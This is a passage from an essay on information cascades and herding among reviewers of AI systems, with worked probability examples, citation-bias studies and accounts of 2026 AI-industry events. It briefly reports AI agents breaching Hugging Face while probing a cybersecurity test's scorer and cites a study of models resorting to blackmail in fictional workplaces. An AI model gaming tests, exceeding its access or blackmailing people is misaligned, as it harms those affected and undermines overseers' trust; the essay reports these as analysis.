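Commercial pressure also reduces how much others can learn from a release. Suppose a rival releases a system with the same misbehavior as the one under review. The rival's tests are 70 percent accurate, but half the time commercial pressure would lead it to release the system whatever the tests showed. It would then release an acceptable system with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 85 percent, and an unacceptable one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 65 percent. The release therefore multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by 85/65, or about 1.31, compared with 70/30, or about 2.33, if the rival always followed its tests.

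A rival under this pressure refuses to release a model only when its tests are unfavorable and it acts on them, so a refusal multiplies the odds by 3/7, just as it would without the pressure. Other developers should therefore learn more from a shelved model than from a released one. OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference, so it is unlikely to have done so for convenience.

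Weak evidence can still start a cascade. If a company's estimate starts at 95 percent, the rival's release raises it to about 96.1 percent. An unfavorable result from the company's own tests would then lower it only to 91.4 percent, still above the bar of 90, so the company would release its system. The rival's release has this effect because 95 percent is already close to the threshold of about 95.5 percent, above which one unfavorable result is not enough to stop a release. If the company wrongly assumed that the rival's decision was based on the rival's tests alone, its estimate would rise to 97.8 percent, and stopping the release would take stronger evidence.

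A delay can also have reasons unrelated to test results. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported his statement that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it had to meet before training. In terms of the cascade models, it had raised its bar without receiving unfavorable evidence. A rival that took the delay as a sign of alarming test results would be mistaken.

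The announcement came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. Six weeks is much shorter than an open-ended pause, and KTVU quoted Amodei as still calling a stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But Anthropic did not wait for its competitors to slow down first, so their pace did not fully determine its own. Amodei considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

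Even the direction of commercial pressure is uncertain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quoted Amodei on "costly delays", and Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days earlier. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose on the news. One day's price doesn't show that investors reward caution. If they did, a company might delay a model that had passed its tests, and rivals could then infer less about the risk from a delay.

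## Expert communities that defer to their own earlier judgments

Researchers in a field usually know what others think of a claim before they make up their own minds, even though they don't judge it in a fixed order and nobody requires a verdict from them. They read each other's papers, see surveys of expert opinion and notice when nobody objects. If they treat these earlier judgments as evidence and add no evidence of their own, a whole field can become confident based on a few findings. Redundancy neglect is harder to avoid in a field than in a chain of review boards, because nobody keeps a list of who relied on whom.

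### How citation turned a hypothesis into a fact

Inclusion body myositis is a disease that damages the muscles. At least 200 journal articles have stated that beta amyloid, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in patients' muscle fibers and injures them. To find out what supported this belief, Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, collected every English-language paper on it in PubMed and mapped the citations between them. The map had 242 papers and 675 citations.

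Four papers reported patient data that supported the claim, and six reported data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibers in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibers. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

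All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. That laboratory also produced two of the contrary papers. In one, it found that inflammatory cells make beta amyloid in every inflammatory muscle disease, so the protein was not unique to this one. The laboratory never cited that result again, although it cited other data papers on beta amyloid 104 times.

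Most researchers probably didn't choose between the two sets of data. Greenberg counted 220,553 *citation paths* (chains of references from one paper to another) supporting the claim, and 95 percent of them passed through four review articles by one research group. These reviews contained no new data and pointed readers to the supportive papers. Greenberg calls this growth in support without new data "amplification".

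Some papers also changed the meaning of what they cited. One group had found no beta amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two, and three later papers cited this as confirmation. Another paper had suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes", and later papers cited it as showing that the deposits come before other damage.

Greenberg then simulated what would have happened if every paper that supported the claim had also cited the contrary data available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six contrary papers became as authoritative as the supportive ones. He did not test whether the claim was true, so his result concerns only how researchers came to believe it. He classified the statements himself, and a colleague checked 17 percent of the papers.

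Greenberg described the belief as "possibly an information cascade". In the strict model, people have contrary evidence and set it aside, but many of these authors may never have heard of the contrary data because no review mentioned it. Greenberg also pointed out that repeating an accepted claim makes it easier to publish and win grants, which could produce the same agreement among people who privately doubted the claim.

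A similar pattern appeared in surgery. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* applied Greenberg's approach to 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove tumors that have spread from the bowel to the lungs. It found that surgeons who believed in the operation cited each other heavily, and that only two citations went to a paper that questioned whether the operation worked. As with tonsillectomy, the agreement doesn't show that the operation is useless, but follow-up studies of patients who had it can't show how they would have done without it.

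Citation bias can also favor findings of harm. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* reports that papers concluding that bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, harms health were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that found no harm.

### Ten experts and two findings

People often judge a scientific question by how many experts agree. In research on whether chlorinated swimming pools cause asthma in children, five of the six most-cited authors worked in the same group, according to *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*. Two of the most-cited papers also had a study in common. A reader who counted authors or papers would overestimate how many times researchers had tested the link.

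Suppose ten experts agree that some AI misbehavior is acceptable, based on two independent findings that are each right 70 percent of the time. With an even prior, the probability that the experts are right is 84 percent, no matter how many of them read each finding. Someone who counted each expert's opinion as a separate finding would get odds of about 4,800 to 1.

The difference matters most when new evidence arrives. The table shows how one independent unfavorable result, also right 70 percent of the time, should change a reader's estimate.

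| What the ten experts relied on | Probability that the behavior is acceptable | After one unfavorable result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent findings | 99.98% | 99.95% |
| Two independent findings | 84% | 70% |
| One finding, published twice | 70% | 50% |

When experts give numerical estimates, a standard formula does the same job. If n experts are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the average of their estimates is as accurate as that of

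n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. Suppose five of the ten experts repeat one finding and five repeat the other. Of the 45 possible pairs of experts, 20 share a source and are perfectly correlated, and the other 25 are uncorrelated. The average correlation is 20/45, and the formula gives exactly two. If seven experts repeat one finding and three repeat the other, their average is worth only about 1.7 findings, because it gives too much weight to the one that more people read. A larger survey doesn't solve the problem either. If the average correlation stays at 0.5, no number of experts is worth more than two independent ones.

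Experts add evidence of their own if they check the analysis, rerun the test or know of a reason to distrust it. The number of independent pieces of evidence therefore usually lies between the number of findings and the number of experts. To work it out, a reader has to ask each expert what they read and what they checked.

### What silence shows

A field can also seem to agree because nobody objects. Suppose ten researchers each study a report of AI misbehavior, and each has independent evidence that is right 70 percent of the time. If everyone with worrying evidence always said so, silence from all ten would be as informative as ten favorable results, and would multiply the odds that the behavior is acceptable by about 4,800.

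Now suppose that a worried researcher speaks up only 10 percent of the time, because objecting takes effort or might annoy an employer. If the behavior is unacceptable, each researcher has a 7 percent chance of objecting, and all ten stay silent 48 percent of the time. If it is acceptable, all ten stay silent 74 percent of the time. The silence multiplies the odds that the behavior is acceptable by only about 1.5. An outsider who doesn't know how readily researchers speak up can't tell how strong this evidence is.

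### Cascades toward alarm

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein studied how a community can come to fear something too much. They started from the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people talk about a danger, others recall it more easily and judge it more likely, so they talk about it too. Some people also join in to win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately think. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an *availability cascade*.

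In the basic cascade model, confidence stops rising after the first few verdicts, but in an availability cascade it can keep growing without new evidence because each repetition makes a danger seem more plausible.

Kuran and Sunstein's main examples are scares. They treat Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a former chemical dump, as a case of costly public error about a risk. They also describe "availability entrepreneurs", activists, companies or officials who publicize vivid cases to advance an agenda, but they acknowledge that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Judging a danger by how easily it comes to mind can also make people too calm, since a danger that has never produced a memorable disaster is hard to picture. This last point is an inference from the mechanism, and their cases don't test it.

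### Sharing results too early

In all these examples, evidence gets lost or counted twice, but a community can go wrong even when its members share every result and interpret it correctly. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this with models published in 2007 and 2010, in which scientists choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each scientist uses whichever method seems better and learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. Using the old method reveals nothing about the new one, so if everyone gives up on the new method, nobody learns more about it. In the models, scientists who saw everyone's results settled the question faster than those who saw only a few colleagues' results, but were more likely to settle on the worse method.

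In a simplified example, ten laboratories are 55 percent confident that a new treatment is better than the old one, and it is. In each round, every laboratory that still favors the new treatment runs one trial, which is right 70 percent of the time. If the laboratories all see every result, they share the same estimate and all abandon the treatment as soon as unfavorable results outnumber favorable ones. This happens about 6 percent of the time, and after that nobody tests the treatment again.

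If each laboratory sees only its own results, it has a 43 percent chance of giving up on the better treatment. The chance that all ten give up is only about 1 in 4,800, and any that persist can eventually publish and persuade the rest. But until then, about four of the ten laboratories use the worse treatment.

Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that sharing less helps only when the problem is hard, for example because the two methods are nearly equal or there is little data. In the example, if trials were right 90 percent of the time, laboratories that shared everything would wrongly abandon the treatment only about once in 7,000 times. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), which studies a related model, notes that small changes to such models can change their results significantly, so it is unclear how well they apply to real science. *Social learning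 strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) found that well-connected groups did better when members copied the most common solution, while sparsely connected groups did better when members copied the most successful person.

Sharing opinions can even rescue a community. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated a dispute between two theories of burning. In one, burning things release a substance called phlogiston and get lighter; in the other, they take up oxygen and get heavier. In the simulation, burning things got heavier. Eight agents paid attention only to weight, and eight only to how much gas the fire took up, which was the same under both theories.

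When the agents shared only what they would expect to observe under each theory, the gas group came to favor phlogiston and the weight group favored oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favored oxygen. The gas group had no useful evidence of its own, so it did well to defer. But the weight group happened to have the right evidence, and the simulation doesn't show what would happen if a confident group were mistaken.

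### Arguments about deference

People who worry about AI risk have argued for years about when to defer to experts, often on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites that many AI safety researchers read. Gregory Lewis argued in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that people should usually adopt the view of the relevant experts, even when their own reasoning points elsewhere, because they rarely have good grounds to think they reason better than the experts do. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that experts and institutions often fail in ways an outsider can recognize, and that habitual modesty stops people from noticing these failures.

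In the cascade models, deferring makes each person more likely to be right, but if everyone always defers, the group ends up with less evidence.

Lewis suggested keeping two estimates, one based on your own view of the arguments and another that also takes into account what others think. Michael Aird (2021) discussed the first on the forum as an "independent impression". Suppose ten people report a 20 percent chance of some disaster, and nine of them took the number from the tenth. If they report only their final estimates, a reader sees ten forecasts, but if they also report their independent impressions, the reader can see that nine people had little to add. These arguments are about how to reason and don't measure how much people in the field copy each other.

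### How people retold one incident

The reaction to the Hugging Face breach shows how both alarm and reassurance can go further than the evidence supports. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI said that its models had been extremely focused on solving a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and had concluded that Hugging Face might host solutions to it. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

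In early August, Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office said in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic models had "indiscriminately hacked" real organizations. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's and METR's accounts, which both describe agents with a narrow purpose. A month later, legislators called recent incidents of this kind a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They may well be right, but they were responding to the same reports as everyone else, so their alarm is not further evidence of how dangerous the models are.

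Reassuring claims about the same event also spread. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that no models "planned for upcoming release" had taken part. OpenAI had also disclosed that one of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released. Both statements can be true, but repeating only the first could give the impression that customers had no access to either model.

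A similar mistake could follow from a more recent finding. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional workplace, and that it had not seen such behavior in real use. That was true of the models and evidence available in June 2025. Anyone who cited the report a year later as proof that such behavior happens only in contrived tests would turn a limited observation into a general fact, as some of the muscle researchers did. It is unknown how often people have done this, and finding out would require a citation map like Greenberg's.

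### Private concern becomes public

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that capabilities might soon advance faster than people could understand or control, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the public list made that day had 1,134 signers (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By August 2, Willison (2026) reported 1,324.

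Several signers wanted to change what people in the field knew about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in different companies and countries see that the others also want to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi took the number of signatures as strong evidence that support was greater than people had thought. If so, anyone who took the earlier silence as a sign of confidence read too much into it.

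Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 withheld their names, which suggests that some still expected speaking openly to harm them. thezvi quoted a rough estimate that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or not heard of the statement.

The signatures are not independent judgments either. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the breach was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". An event like that could prompt many people to sign at once, much as Kuran and Sunstein describe. Later signers could also see that chief scientists at several companies had signed and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. This made signing safer, and perhaps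 made the statement more persuasive to people who hadn't thought much about the question.

A signature also gives little detail about the signer's judgment. The 70 signers who left public comments had quite different views. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, and signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a hurried one. Some commenters also gave evidence, such as Dawn Song of Meta, who cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities.

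The mild wording helped attract so many signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could destroy civilization, complained that the statement played down the danger. thezvi also wanted stronger wording, but thought a blunter text would have had fewer signers.

The statement became stronger as others retold it. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signers had urged the government to slow AI development, before quoting their actual request. Someone who cited only the headline would attribute to Hadfield and Sawyer a demand that neither had made.

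## Telling a cascade from other reasons for agreement

Five reviewers who all approve a system may be copying one another, but the approvals alone don't prove it. The reviewers may all be right, or they may have read the same report. They may also fear punishment, want to protect their reputations or match a competitor, or have let their standards slip over the years. Several of these can be true at once, and each needs a different remedy.

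*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) distinguishes "intentional" herding, in which people change a decision because of what others did, from "spurious" herding, in which people with similar problems and similar information make the same choice separately. For example, if interest rates suddenly rise, many investors may sell shares without reacting to each other. Someone who sees only the sales can't easily tell this from intentional herding.

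### Agreement without copying

The simplest explanation for agreement is that every reviewer's own tests gave the right answer. How often reviewers should agree for this reason depends on how accurate the tests are. If five reviewers decide separately and follow tests that are 70 percent accurate, they will be unanimous about 17 percent of the time, and the chance that they are unanimous on ten systems in a row is about 1 in 50 million. With tests that are 99 percent accurate, that chance is about 60 percent. So if reviewers admit that their tests are unreliable but almost never disagree, something other than independent testing must explain their agreement.

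Reviewers can agree without copying one another. If they all read the same report, they may agree every time, and if the report is wrong, they will all be wrong. A strong shared prior has the same effect, as when the five boards started with a prior of 96 percent and approved regardless of their test results.

Slipping standards are harder to spot because reviewers still respond to evidence. A result that once led to refusal now leads to approval, as with the damaged seals at NASA. One check is to give today's reviewers an old file without telling them the outcome. If they approve a system their predecessors refused on the same facts, the standard has probably changed.

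### Protecting a reputation

Two years before the first cascade papers, *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) argued that managers who worry about their standing in the labor market may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information, a behavior called *reputational herding*.

To apply their model to reviews, suppose each reviewer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and nobody, including the reviewer, knows which. A skilled reviewer's tests are right 90 percent of the time and an unskilled reviewer's 50 percent, so a reviewer's tests are right 70 percent of the time on average. Skilled reviewers always get the same result as each other because they detect the same features of the system, while unskilled reviewers' results are independent noise. The misbehavior is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable, and everyone eventually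 learns which it was. Observers then estimate how likely each reviewer is to be skilled, and reviewers care only about that estimate. *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides by Moreno de Barreda (2011), sets out this symmetric version. The numbers here are only illustrative.

The first reviewer follows their own tests because the tests are the best guide to being right, and a reviewer whose verdict proves right has a 64 percent chance of being skilled, compared with 17 percent for one whose verdict proves wrong.

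Now suppose the first reviewer approved and the second gets an unfavorable result, so the odds are even. The table shows how likely observers would think it is that the second reviewer is skilled, if they assumed the verdict honestly reflected the tests.

| Second reviewer's verdict | If it proves right | If it proves wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves, like the first | 66% | 33% | 50% |
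| Refuses | 60% | 7% | 33% |

The second reviewer therefore approves. Observers who understand this learn nothing from the approval and keep their estimate at 50 percent, which is still higher than 33 percent.

Refusing puts the second reviewer's reputation at risk mainly because the refusal may prove wrong. Two skilled reviewers never disagree, so a disagreement shows that at least one is unskilled, and a lone reviewer who was wrong is the obvious one to suspect. If both reviewers approved and were wrong, they may both have been skilled and unlucky. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, connect the model to John Maynard Keynes's remark that it is better "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". The remark goes too far for this example, where a reviewer who is right alone has a 60 percent chance of being skilled, compared with 33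 percent for one who is wrong along with the other reviewer. The second reviewer conforms because nobody knows in advance who will be right.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that this herding required skilled people's evidence to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that correlation usually isn't necessary. If skilled reviewers' results are independent, a reviewer's reputation depends only on being right, and at exactly even odds the second reviewer gains nothing by copying. But if the prior probability that approval is right is 60 percent, two conflicting results cancel and leave it at 60 percent, so the second reviewer approves because approval is more likely to prove right.

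If the organization required 70 percent confidence for approval, approving at 60 percent would be a mistake. A reviewer who cared about that bar would refuse, while one who cared only about being right would approve. Raising the stakes should therefore change the first reviewer's verdict but not the second's, provided that observers reward being right and ignore how much harm a mistake does.

Reputational herding can also persist despite evidence that would break any cascade. In another example from Ottaviani and Sørensen, some tests prove whether the misbehavior is acceptable. Suppose skilled reviewers find such proof 15 percent of the time and unskilled ones 10 percent, and two skilled reviewers again always get the same result. The first reviewer approves, and the second finds proof that the misbehavior is unacceptable. If the second refuses and everyone later sees that the refusal was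 right, observers still lower their estimate of the probability that this reviewer is skilled from 50 to about 44 percent, because two skilled reviewers would have agreed. A reviewer who cared only about reputation would still approve.

People who have private reasons to think they are skilled are more willing to disagree. In the example with the table, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula implies that the second reviewer will use their own evidence if they privately think they are more than two thirds likely to be skilled. Some less able reviewers will then disagree just to look confident. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* finds, in a newer model, that decision makers with a high reputation herd less. Hirshleifer and Teoh describe a 1995 model by Jeffrey Zwiebel in which average managers herd but very good and very poor ones don't. If a reviewer's standing predicts dissent better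 than their evidence does, reputation is more likely than a cascade to explain the agreement.

### Sanctions, superiors and competitors

Fear can make people agree even when they have no doubt about the facts. Hirshleifer and Teoh's example is a dictatorship that jails or tortures dissidents. An employee might fear losing a promotion, and an outside evaluator might fear losing the next contract. Hirshleifer and Teoh also describe a 1993 model by Canice Prendergast in which subordinates recommend what their superiors already believe. Even the first reviewer, who has no earlier verdict to copy, can do this.

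People may also gain from making the same choice. Email, for example, is more useful when others use it too. A company that releases a system because a rival did may be in a similar position, as with the competitor clauses discussed earlier.

Reputation and the choices of others can also work together. Hirshleifer and Teoh describe Raghuram Rajan's 1994 model of banks that hide bad loans by not setting money aside for losses. When the economy is poor, even good banks lose money, so a bank that admits its losses harms its reputation less if other banks are admitting theirs. Rajan found this pattern of delay followed by sudden, simultaneous action among New England banks in the 1990s. One can infer from this model of banks that, if AI developers behaved the same way, several might report no problems for a long time and then all report problems within a few weeks, although none had just discovered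 them.

### Tests that separate the explanations

For each explanation, the table shows how a reviewer who has approved a system would probably respond to three changes and what their written reasons would probably mention. The last two rows assume the reviewer still knows what the company wants or what its current standards are.

| Reason for approving | Reviewer's own tests turn unfavorable | Earlier verdicts hidden | One unfavorable result published to everyone | Written reasons mention |
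|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Still approves | Follows own tests | Own tests matter again | Earlier approvals |
| Strong evidence of their own | May refuse | No change | Little change | Own tests |
| Same evidence as others | Little change | No change | Depends on the shared evidence | The same report |
| Reputation | Still approves | Follows own tests | Own tests may matter again | Hard to predict |
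| Matching a competitor | Still approves | May refuse if the release is hidden too | Little change | The market |
| Fear of sanctions | Still approves | Still approves | Still approves | The official position |
| Lower standard | Refuses only if the result is very bad | No change | Little change | Precedent and new analysis |

The first column gives the most direct test, since in a cascade reviewers would reach the same verdict whatever their private evidence. A developer could run it by giving reviewers the same record of approvals with different test results. If their verdicts don't change, the reviewers are not using their evidence, but this doesn't show whether information, reputation or fear is the cause.

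Hiding the earlier verdicts separates fear from cascades and reputational herding, because a frightened reviewer still knows what the boss wants. It doesn't separate cascades from reputational herding, which Ottaviani and Sørensen found work identically when results are independent and each is either favorable or unfavorable. Changing the order of reviewers doesn't separate them either. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in *Information Aggregation in Debate* (2001) that order also matters when experts speak in turn and want to look like good forecasters. Removing names from the verdicts would help, because anonymous reviewers have no reputation to protect. If they still follow the record, they are probably treating it as evidence.

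Reviewers can test how much evidence lies behind the approvals by publishing a small amount of new evidence. In the earlier example, with a prior of 95 percent and an approval threshold of 90 percent, the public belief is 97.8 percent after one approval and still 97.8 percent after five. Publishing one unfavorable result from a test that is 70 percent accurate lowers it to 95 percent. The next board is then in the first board's position and will refuse if its own tests are unfavorable. If the five approvals had reflected five favorable results, the public belief would fall only from 99.92 to 99.8 percent, and the next board would approve even if its own tests were unfavorable. But boards that mistake copied approvals for independent evidence would also keep approving, so continued approval after the disclosure doesn't rule out copying.

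Written reasons are the easiest evidence to collect but also the weakest, because someone who copied a verdict can still cite a test to justify it. Reasons that mention only earlier approvals are a stronger sign of a cascade, because they give later readers no new evidence.

### Why field data rarely settle the question

Researchers who study real decisions usually can't change what people know. In finance, according to Bikhchandani and Sharma, they usually control for public information and then check whether investors' choices are still correlated. Any remaining correlation may come from cascades, concern for reputation or the way firms pay fund managers. Telling these causes apart would require data on what investors expected, and such data are scarce. Controlling for public information can also fail, because researchers may not know everything investors knew. Bikhchandani and Sharma cite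 a survey by the economist Charles Manski, who argued that statistical methods cannot solve the basic problem when researchers see only outcomes.

Stock analysts' forecasts can agree for several reasons. According to *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, analysts forecast earnings in sequence, and their forecasts are correlated because of informational, reputational or naive herding. Analysts also share biases from their employers' banking business and their own career concerns, which could make their forecasts similar even if they never saw each other's.

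Dates can sometimes rule out copying as the reason for agreement. Bikhchandani and Sharma point out that investors rarely learn about each other's holdings of a particular stock in time to copy them, so similar trades in one stock are poor evidence of intentional herding. Likewise, a reviewer of AI misbehavior can't have copied a verdict they didn't know about when they decided.

The amount of agreement can be misleading too. Hirshleifer and Teoh cite a 2001 paper by Nelson showing that people often agree less in a cascade than they would if all the evidence were public, because public evidence leads everyone to the right answer. In the basic model, late reviewers nearly always agree whether they see all the earlier results or just the verdicts, but only those who see the results are almost always right. Hirshleifer and Teoh therefore suggest looking for high agreement without high accuracy.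 In reviews of AI misbehavior, this requires finding out later whether each approval was right, which may be impossible if the harm is hard to see.

The best field evidence comes from experiments in which researchers create the earlier choice themselves, as with the randomly assigned ratings already described. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a 1969 experiment by Stanley Milgram, Leonard Bickman and Lawrence Berkowitz, whose assistants stared upward and drew crowds who did the same. There was nothing to see, so shared evidence couldn't explain the crowds.

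A similar experiment would give people who review AI systems the same file, with an earlier approval added to a random half of the copies. The difference in approval rates would measure the influence of that approval. Experiments described earlier came close to this with language models, but none used human reviewers of AI systems. Kidney patients who learned from refusals are the nearest comparison among human decisions with serious stakes.

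### The case against applying the model to AI reviews

Many reviewers of AI systems see detailed test results as well as verdicts. This is the best objection to calling their agreement a cascade, because a pure cascade can't form if everyone sees the evidence and interprets it correctly. Anthropic's board receives a report with test results and reasoning, so the basic model doesn't describe the board's situation well.

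But people who see the same public results can still form private opinions about them. Bikhchandani and Sharma give the example of investors who all see a government's economic data but judge privately whether the government has doctored it. Reviewers may likewise all read the same report and form their own opinions of whether the test could have missed something. If each opinion is right 70 percent of the time and reviewers pass on only their verdicts, the basic model applies to those opinions. Hirshleifer and Teoh also cite a model by V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe in which people can share information but cascades persist because they have no incentive to report it truthfully. That is less of a problem for colleagues who all want the right decision.

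Reviewers may also find the results too hard to use. Hirshleifer and Teoh report evidence from Kim and Pantzalis that stock analysts seem to herd more on companies with several lines of business, which are harder to analyze. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the director of a firm that collects analysts' forecasts told the US House of Representatives that forecasts tend to be closer together when analysts can't understand a company's accounts. These observations are consistent with analysts copying one another, but analysts who don't understand the accounts may instead all rely on the company's own guidance.

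A second objection is that reviewers work together repeatedly, while each person in the basic model decides once. Colleagues learn whose judgment to trust, talk to each other and can correct old decisions. Hirshleifer and Teoh agree that people who repeat similar decisions and keep receiving new information become very accurate, although they may do badly at first. Reviewers who run new tests each time should therefore escape a wrong cascade. But people who will meet again have more reason to protect their reputations and avoid offending each other, which makes other kinds of herding more likely.

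Old approvals may also be weak evidence about a new model. Hirshleifer and Teoh describe work by Perktold in which the value of each option changes over time, and cascades repeatedly form and break. How much change it takes to break a cascade depends on what reviewers believe. In the earlier example of a successor model, boards that read the record correctly start with a 97.8 percent estimate that the model's behavior is acceptable, and changed behavior is acceptable only 80 percent of the time. If they think there is more than about a 13 percent chance that new training has changed the behavior, their starting estimate falls below 95.5 percent, and the first board will refuse after an unfavorable result. If they treat the successor as a minor variant, the old approval still decides the outcome.

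Finally, people may be calm for good reason, because many releases have caused no harm. The basic model leaves out the results of earlier decisions, and Hirshleifer and Teoh agree that these results can break a cascade. A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when the possible harm is rarer. Suppose 30 similar releases have passed without visible harm. If a tenth of such releases caused noticeable harm, a record this clean would occur only 4 percent of the time, so it is good evidence that the rate is lower. If one in a thousand caused a disaster, 30 releases would pass without one 97 percent of the time, so the record would be almost no evidence against that risk.

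Hirshleifer and Teoh describe a model by Cao and Hirshleifer in which wrong cascades form even though everyone sees how well each chosen option worked, because nobody sees how the rejected option would have done. Similarly, people can learn after an AI system's release that approving it was a mistake, at least if the harm is visible, but if a developer wrongly holds a system back, nobody sees how it would have behaved in use.

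### A cascade neither proves nor excuses negligence

In the basic model, every reviewer runs their tests, reasons correctly and tries to be right, but the group can settle on the wrong verdict. A wrong consensus therefore doesn't show that anyone was careless.

A reviewer in a cascade may still be at fault for skipping required tests, hiding an unfavorable result or failing to ask how many of the earlier approvals were copies. Reviewers can also have duties that people in the models don't have. An evaluator hired to report independent findings should report them even when the earlier approvals are good reason to expect that the system is acceptable. If the evaluator withholds an unfavorable result and approves the system, the verdict may be the best available guess, but the client hasn't received the evidence it paid for.

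Skipping a test can also be rational in the model where checking takes effort, because the test is unlikely to change the verdict. That explains why someone might skip it, but whether they were entitled to depends on their job.

### Records that would settle the matter

To distinguish the explanations after the fact, an investigator would need more than a list of verdicts.

| Record | What it would show |
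|---|---|
| Each reviewer's judgment before seeing any other | Whether earlier verdicts changed it |
| Test results and documents available at each stage, with dates | Whether reviewers had separate evidence, and whether unfavorable results got lost |
| Earlier verdicts each reviewer knew about, with dates | Whether copying was possible |
| Dissent, including dissent that a reviewer later withdrew | Whether private doubts disappeared from the official record |
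| The approval bar, written down before the tests | Whether the evidence improved or the standard fell |

The first record is the most useful. If four of five boards initially favored refusal and then approved after seeing the first board's verdict, shared evidence could not easily explain the change. It would still be unclear whether they had deferred to the first board's judgment or feared contradicting it. The records of dissent and confidential interviews might show which.

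Under the policies described earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI keep parts of this record. Both publish test results, Anthropic in its Risk Reports and OpenAI in its system cards. Anthropic also sends staff comments to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gives them some record of dissent. OpenAI requires staff to record which conditions would make a model's risks unacceptable, which is close to writing down an approval bar in advance.

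Neither company's published policies require reviewers to record a judgment before they learn what earlier reviewers decided. Without that record, outsiders can see the evidence a company reported and its decision, but not whether any reviewer changed their mind.

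## What breaks a wrong consensus

A cascade that settled on the wrong verdict can end without anyone finding out how it began. In the basic model, a little new public evidence is often enough to end it, because the public belief is only slightly stronger than one reviewer's own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade *fragile* if publishing one finding, no stronger than a single reviewer's private evidence, could make the next reviewer's verdict depend on their own tests again.

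### One ordinary finding

In the basic model with p = 0.7 and reviewers who flip a coin at a tie, the odds that the misbehavior is acceptable are about 3.05 to 1 after two approvals. A reviewer whose own result is unfavorable lowers those odds to 1.31 to 1 and still approves.

If someone then publishes an unfavorable result that is also right 70 percent of the time, the public odds fall to 1.31 to 1. A reviewer whose own tests are unfavorable now has odds of 0.56 to 1, a probability of 36 percent, and refuses, while a reviewer with favorable tests still approves. The result would have the same effect after three thousand approvals, because the copied approvals never raised the public odds.

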